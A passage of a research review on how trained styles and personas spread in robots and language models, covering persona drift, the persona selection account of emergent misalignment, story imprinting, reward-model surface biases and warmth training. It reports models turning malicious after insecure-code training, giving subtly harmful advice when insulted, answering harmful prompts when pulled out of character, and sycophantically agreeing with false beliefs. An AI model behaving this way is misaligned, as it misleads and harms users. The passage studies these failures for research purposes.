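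Zhou and colleagues then used the gains from one pair to predict another, in 42 combinations. They allowed one adjustment for overall strength, as in the more lenient test of transfer. In 40 of the 42 cases, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single shared multiplier fitted to the new model, and significantly worse in 29 of those.

An invented example shows how borrowing gains from another model can hurt predictions. Suppose that risk tolerance and age each have an effect of 1 before training. Training multiplies these effects by 3 and 1 in the first model, and by 1.5 each in the second. If we borrow the first model's gains to predict the second's, the best single adjustment is to multiply them by 0.6. This gives 1.8 and 0.6, which are both wrong. Multiplying both original effects by 1.5 would have been exactly right.

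A second adjustable number removed these losses by letting the researchers shrink the differences between the borrowed gains, all the way to a single shared multiplier. But the median improvement over the shared multiplier was then only 0.03 percent of the total squared effect. The apparent success came almost entirely from fitting the new model rather than from the borrowed pattern.

Rewording the prompt could also spoil a pattern within the same pair of models. In all six pairs tested, gains fitted to the new wording predicted significantly better than the old gains did after one adjustment to their strength. Changing only the examples in the prompt weakened the pattern less, and the old pattern was still useful in four of the six pairs.

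These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Mukherjee and colleagues, whose five models largely shared the same lines, because the two studies test different things. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a trait into each model and asked how often it appeared in another subject. Zhou and colleagues described a person in the prompt, without further training, and asked whether the relative influence of 57 attributes followed the same pattern in different models. All models might become sycophantic in finance after learning to be sycophantic in law, even if age affects a simulated voter's answers more than gender in some models and less in others. The study of prompted personas therefore gives little reason to doubt that a trained character can reach new subjects, though it does give a reason to doubt that detailed measurements of a persona in one model will apply to another.

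### Conversations that pull a model out of character

Models have recognizable traits even when nobody has given them an unusual character. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) examined a large, varied set of real runs by AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It found that each model had a distinct profile of traits that held across tasks and the software that ran it. As with people, a recognizable profile doesn't show that one general setting governs everything a model does.

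A model can also drift from its default character within a single conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift using the models' internal activity. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role. The assistant axis is the difference between the average for the default assistant and the average for all the roles. A model's position on this axis shows how close its current activity is to the default.

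The researchers then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

The content of each message mattered more than the length of the conversation. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept a model near its default. Messages that disclosed emotional pain, demanded to know what the AI was experiencing, or asked for writing in a particular voice moved it away from that default. The content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. So a model may return to its default if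 the user goes back to asking about code.

Moving away from the default isn't necessarily bad, since a model should sound different when it writes a ghost story than when it edits a report. But it increases the risk of harm. When Lu and colleagues gave models various roles and asked them harmful questions, models further from the default gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the default.

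Lu and colleagues reduced the risk by preventing the model's internal activity from moving too far along the axis. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers by almost 60 percent on prompts designed to elicit them, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

The characters that Maiya and colleagues trained have not been tested this way. Their experiments used conversations of one or two turns and direct instructions to drop the character. A character that holds up in those experiments might still fade in a long conversation with someone in distress, when a user might most want it to be reliable.

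### Why traits spread together

Strangely, a model trained to write insecure code can become hostile in conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict text written by and about all sorts of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training, in which it answers users' questions, selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, each training example acts as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the assistant malicious in other ways too.

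Invented numbers show how strong such evidence could be. Suppose a model's earlier training implies a 98 percent chance that the assistant is honest and a 2 percent chance that it is malicious. An honest programmer writes insecure code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one half the time. After one insecure program, the chance that the assistant is malicious is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

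If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest programmer would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the chance that the programmer is malicious would stay at 2 percent. This would explain why Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on insecure code with an educational purpose. Marks and colleagues describe a technique based on the same idea, called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behavior to the training examples. This prevents the behavior from spreading.

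Researchers found a pattern of internal activity in misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and this pattern controlled much of the bad behavior. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the training that caused the misalignment seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They discuss behavior that is hard to attribute to any human-like character, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and suggest that such cases are failed attempts to simulate a competent assistant. This may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any odd behavior could be explained as a failed simulation.

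The assistant's character can also affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to write. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's unfinished message that offered two tasks and let a coin flip decide between them. When heads meant a task that the model usually prefers and tails meant a harmful one, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many such pairs of tasks.

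The account also leaves open how far a trait should spread. Unsafe medical advice provides the same evidence about the assistant's character whichever layers are trained on it, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that the unsafe behavior spread less when only late layers were trained. The spread must therefore depend on how the network learns as well as on what the examples imply about the assistant.

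*Story Imprinting* (2026) poses a more direct challenge, using models trained on short stories about people. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one character advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which a user insulted it, compared with 0.9 percent after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite. The test conversations covered situations absent from the stories.

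Preferences carried over as well, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, an adviser's body language suggested that they liked working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, or the reverse, but their advice was good either way. When offered a choice between the two kinds of task, the model, Kimi-K2.6, chose spreadsheets 66 percent of the time after stories in which the adviser liked them, 16 percent after stories in which the adviser disliked them, and 43 percent after neutral stories. The preference also spread to tasks that were not in the stories. Models that had learned to like spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over finding comforting books and films 61 percent of the time, up from 36 percent after neutral stories. Learning to dislike spreadsheets lowered that figure only slightly, to 32 percent.

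The assistant picked up quirks more often from characters who resembled it. In some stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. To rule out a preference for one topic, the researchers also trained models with the topics swapped. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of tests and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 percent. With a system prompt instructing it to be dismissive, the assistant showed the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the helpful characters' quirk.

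The researchers argue that this complicates the persona selection account. A story about a helpful person who talks about bees is not direct evidence about the assistant, and the model is unlikely to have already learned a character with this quirk that it only had to select. They suggest instead that the model learns to continue in a certain way from a certain internal state, and does the same whenever a new situation produces a similar state. A defender of persona selection could reply that the stories changed the model's picture of helpful people in general, including the assistant. If so, training can change the available characters as well as select among them.

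On either view, a trait should reach furthest into situations that the model represents as similar, which may not be the ones a developer expects. In another experiment, the advisers in the stories differed only in their university, which appeared on objects such as cups and sweatshirts. Although nobody had trained the assistant to identify with any university, it picked up the quirk of advisers from elite universities in 49.6 percent of tests and the quirk of advisers from less prestigious ones in 21.7 percent.

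## When does one style impose the wrong constraints?

A style can carry over to a new task and still do harm. A robot may have learned the intended style but face a task that needs a different one, as when it learned caution from carrying cups and now has to catch a falling plate. Or people's comparisons may have taught the robot the wrong style, and nobody noticed because the training tasks never exposed the mistake. These failures may look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies.

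### A good style in a task that needs something else

Suppose a robot has to spread glue on a board, and the glue goes on best when the hand moves at 10 centimeters per second. The robot also has a cautious style, whose cost is lowest at 4 centimeters per second. If x is the speed, the robot minimizes

½(x − 10)² + ½λ(x − 4)²

The first term is the task cost, and the second is the style cost multiplied by its weight λ. At the minimum, the slope (x − 10) + λ(x − 4) is zero, so

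x = (10 + 4λ) / (1 + λ)

The robot moves at 8.8 centimeters per second when λ = 0.25 and at 7 when λ = 1. Every positive λ makes it slower than the glue requires.

A weak style adds little to the task cost, though, because the task cost hardly changes near its minimum. At λ = 0.1, the robot moves at about 9.5 centimeters per second, which raises the task cost by 0.15 and lowers the style cost by 3.1. At λ = 1, the style raises the task cost by 4.5, about 30 times as much, but lowers the style cost by only about four times as much.

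Now let y be the height of the robot's elbow above the board, which makes no difference to the glue. The cautious style has its lowest cost at a height of 20 centimeters, so the total becomes

½(x − 10)² + ½λ[(x − 4)² + (y − 20)²]

Only the style term contains y, the elbow's height, so for any positive λ the robot holds its elbow at 20 centimeters without changing the task cost. Similarly, people can leave a movement error uncorrected when it does not harm the task.

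Transfer therefore doesn't hurt task performance when at least one of the best ways of doing the task also has the lowest possible style cost. For smooth, bowl-shaped costs like these, that is the only harmless case. When a robot chooses among a few distinct options, transfer can also be harmless if λ is too small to change the choice.

The condition applies to the style cost as a whole, so the way a designer writes that cost matters. Suppose the cautious style required only that the elbow's height in centimeters be twice the hand's speed in centimeters per second. The robot could then spread the glue at 10 centimeters per second with its elbow at 20 centimeters and satisfy both costs perfectly. A style that relates one quantity to another can adjust to a new task more easily than one that fixes each separately.

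### What comparisons cannot identify

Suppose people compare videos of a robot carrying cups and pick the more cautious movement in each pair. The designer assumes that the style cost is a × speed + b × tilt and wants to learn the weights a and b. But in these videos, slow movements are always level and fast ones always tilted. If we scale the two features so that movements A and B differ by the same amount d in both, then

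C(A) − C(B) = a × d + b × d = (a + b) × d

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + b) × d))

The judges' choices can determine the sum a + b but not how to divide it between speed and tilt, and more pairs of the same kind would not help.

How the weight is divided between speed and tilt matters when the two no longer increase together. In the cup pair, both are 1 for the slow movement and 2 for the fast one. Suppose the robot now has to carry a long plank past a person. It can move slowly with the plank tilted (speed 1, tilt 3) or quickly with the plank level (speed 3, tilt 1). The table compares three sets of weights that fit the cup videos equally well.

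| Weight on speed (a) | Weight on tilt (b) | Predicted choice of the slow, level cup | Predicted choice of the slow, tilted plank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 2% |

The fitting procedure determines which row the robot ends up with. If the procedure starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps, the two weights always change by the same amount, so the robot ends up with the middle row. It then has no preference between carrying a plank slowly past someone and rushing past them, even if the judges cared only about speed.

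Features of real data seldom vary together so perfectly. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of direct preference optimization to analyze what happens when features are only partly correlated. They describe two ways in which a language model can learn to favor an irrelevant feature such as length. Preferred answers may be longer on average, so that length directly predicts the choice. Length may also vary with quality, in which case the model gives length some of the weight it should give quality. Both problems depend on the kind of comparisons used, so collecting more of the same kind does not remove them.

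A real model has to infer quality from the text, and length is one of the easiest clues to use. If the model could instead measure quality perfectly, and judges followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and cared only about quality, enough comparisons would bring the weight on length down to zero, unless quality and length always varied together.

### Surface features in reward models

Many developers train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train a language model to earn high scores from it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked one on a leading benchmark, and found that surface features affected the scores of all five.

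A test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). If a model's choices depended only on correctness, it would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were biased against padding and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

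The reward models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6 percent, when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise get right, they favored the user's answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type to the known biases. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models score close to chance on the hardest part of a benchmark that controls for style.

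Benchmarks can contain the same clues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that searches text for shortcuts, and applies it to RewardBench2, the benchmark that Fein and colleagues used to check general performance. In one part of RewardBench2, nine of the ten strongest clues to the preferred answer were features other than particular words, mostly ones such as length and formatting. A reward model that relies on them could do well on the benchmark without judging quality.

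Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

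Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. To find out, a developer has to examine what the language model writes after training. Similarly, a frozen classifier's faults appear only when a new controller trains against it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies, and none of the reports included the evidence needed to show that the remedy worked.

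### Changing one style disturbs others

So far the style has been fixed, but a user might want to adjust it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained simulated humanoids to walk with five adjustable preferences: saving energy, swinging the arms, lifting the feet, stepping wide and moving smoothly. A single controller received a weight for each preference, with the weights always adding up to 1, and earned a separate reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed.

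They then raised each weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how the five style scores changed. A preference's response is the average slope of its own score. For example, a response of 0.79 means the score rose by about 0.71 over that range, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its disturbance is the average size of the slopes of the other four scores.

They also compared ways of combining the rewards. Early combination adds the rewards together before the controller learns from them. Late combination estimates how each action affects each reward separately, then adds the estimates. The table shows the results in ProtoMotions, the first of two simulators.

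| Preference | Response, early | Disturbance, early | Response, late | Disturbance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Swinging the arms | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Lifting the feet | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Stepping wide | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Moving smoothly | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With early combination, asking the humanoid to save energy or move smoothly changed the other styles more, on average, than the requested one. Late combination reduced the average disturbance from 0.29 to 0.11, but halved the average response, from 0.45 to 0.23, and two preferences hardly worked. Lifting the feet disturbed the other styles by about 0.3 with both methods, perhaps because high steps take more energy however the controller learns them.

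The test probably causes some of the disturbance. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers each of the others from about 0.24 to 0.01. The other styles' scores would probably fall even if the five styles were physically independent.

In the second simulator, MimicKit, late combination again caused less disturbance (0.35 compared with 0.40), but the response was nearly the same (0.49 and 0.51). In ProtoMotions, early combination produced about three times the range of style combinations and nearly twice the task score. In MimicKit, late combination produced the wider range, and the task scores were almost equal. The simulators used different robots, recordings and training settings, so the cause of these differences is unclear.

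Another test, with a simulated car and nine preferences, fits the pattern less well than Huang and colleagues suggest. There, the late method in the table caused slightly more disturbance than early combination, but a method that combined the objectives even later caused the least. All the responses were very small.

### What warmth costs a language model

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a language model can become friendlier without becoming less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. The instructions, included in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to reply like the user's "closest and most supportive friend"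 and validate the user's feelings.

The researchers trained five models on these replies, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. Warm training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

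Four controls tested other explanations:

- On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Errors changed by anything from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13.
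- Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The cold training is the most important control because it suggests that neither the conversations nor the training process caused the errors. However, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the earlier study never trained a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They trained copies of three small models on the original replies from 15,870 conversations from the same source, and other copies on warm versions of those replies. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used.

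| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original / warm replies | Qwen3 8B, original / warm replies | DeepSeek-R1 8B, original / warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between long, rambling conversations and single-question tests.

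That explanation fits their own results but doesn't fully account for the earlier ones. They tested only small models and used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the cold control only on larger models. Almost any such training may degrade small models, while the harm to larger ones may come mainly from the warmth.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results support the case against warmth. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every situation, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 percent. This involved no training, so unsuitable training conversations can't be the cause. The same instruction lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43 to 22 percent but raised its mathematics score from 39 to 65 percent. The effect of warmth depends heavily on the model and the task.

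Shi and colleagues' test also doesn't settle whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. Models trained on either kind of reply resisted the user's view only 2 to 4 percent of the time, so warmth could hardly lower that rate further.

Both failures could help explain why models trained to be warm become less accurate. A warm style conflicts with the task whenever a correct answer has to contradict someone who is upset. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that warmth and agreement often occur together in the human writing that models learn from. If so, a model trained to be warm may also learn to agree, even though nobody asked it to, just as the robot learned to avoid tilting when people only wanted it to slow down.

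### Weaker styles and subordinate styles

The simplest remedy for a conflict is to lower λ. In the glue example, this brings the speed closer to 10 while leaving the elbow at 20, so the robot keeps the part of the style that doesn't interfere with the task. But a λ that is low enough for one task may be too high for another. Suppose the same robot has to sweep a floor, which it does best at 100 centimeters per second. At λ = 0.25, it would move at only 80.8.

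Another option is to give the task priority over the style. The designer limits how much the style can add to the task cost, and the robot minimizes the style cost within that limit. If the limit is 0.5, the robot can depart from the best speed for the task by at most 1 centimeter per second.

| Rule | Speed when 10 is best | Speed when 100 is best |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 7 | 52 |
| λ = 0.25 | 8.8 | 80.8 |
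| Style may add at most 0.5 to the task cost | 9 | 99 |

A limit makes the robot more predictable because the damage no longer grows with the gap between what the style favors and what the task requires. The designer must still decide how much loss is acceptable in each task. Zhou and Dragan set an absolute limit of this kind when they banned collisions for their robot arm.

However, a limit protects only what the task cost measures. If the robot has learned to avoid tilt rather than speed, it will rush past the person with the plank. A task cost that measures only delivery won't prevent this, and lowering λ won't correct the mistake.

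Making style secondary to accuracy is harder in a language model because there is usually no formula for whether an answer is correct. A developer can instruct the model to put accuracy first, but the model may not comply. Shi and colleagues tried prompts that ranked correctness above warmth or warned against agreeing with false claims. Even with the best of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89 percent of the time and Llama 77 percent.

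### Styles that depend on context

A developer can also let the style change with the situation. Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples with a tone chosen for each subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where the user might be wrong, and warm for emotional support. They trained other copies on the same questions, but with a warm tone for every subject.

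The adaptive models did better on a test of honesty, scoring 42 percent compared with 27 for Llama and 51 compared with 22 for Qwen. Adaptive training also raised the rate at which Llama resisted the user's view from 3.7 percent to a still very low 9.6 percent. But the models trained to be warm throughout did slightly better on medical questions and scored higher for empathy in nearly every comparison. Llama also solved far more coding problems with warm training than with adaptive training (50 percent compared with 32).

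The method depends on recognizing the situation. Shi and colleagues assigned tones by dataset, but a single real message may describe symptoms, express fear and contain a false belief. A developer can also divide a style by context only so far before it stops being one style, because if every task needs its own setting, the style has to be learned afresh each time.

### Comparisons that separate the features

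Researchers can correct a wrongly learned style by collecting comparisons in which the features vary independently. In the robot example, judgments about planks would soon show whether people care about speed or tilt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should intervene deliberately when they collect comparisons, instead of relying on whatever variation occurs.

Moya and colleagues propose using ties, which are pairs that people consider equally good but that differ in an irrelevant feature. Suppose judges see two planks moving at the same speed, one tilted by 1 and the other by 3, and call them equally cautious. Training then labels each as the winner half the time. The average error is lowest when the two have the same cost, which requires b = 0. The cup videos already showed that a + b = 2, so a must be 2. The new judgments correct the style without requiring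 the old ones again.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both options the same score. The method therefore selects ties whose options the model scores very differently. Training on these ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger number of randomly chosen ties. If people wrongly judge two options to be equal, ties can't correct the error, as the discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* acknowledges.

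For warmth, the corresponding examples would be warm replies that disagree with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using responses from skilled therapists, but they have not tested this. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined training for warmth with a persona low in agreeableness. Every model became warmer than it was originally, and safety improved, but general knowledge declined modestly. This is early evidence that training can separate warmth from compliance.

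Varied comparisons may also show that no single set of weights is right. People might object to a tilted cup of coffee but not to a tilted plank, so a fixed weight on tilt would be wrong for one of them. The designer could give each kind of object its own weight, but every new kind would then require learning a new weight. It might be better to replace tilt with the risk of spilling something or hurting someone. The robot could estimate that risk for objects the judges never saw, so the same style cost could apply to both the cup and the plank.
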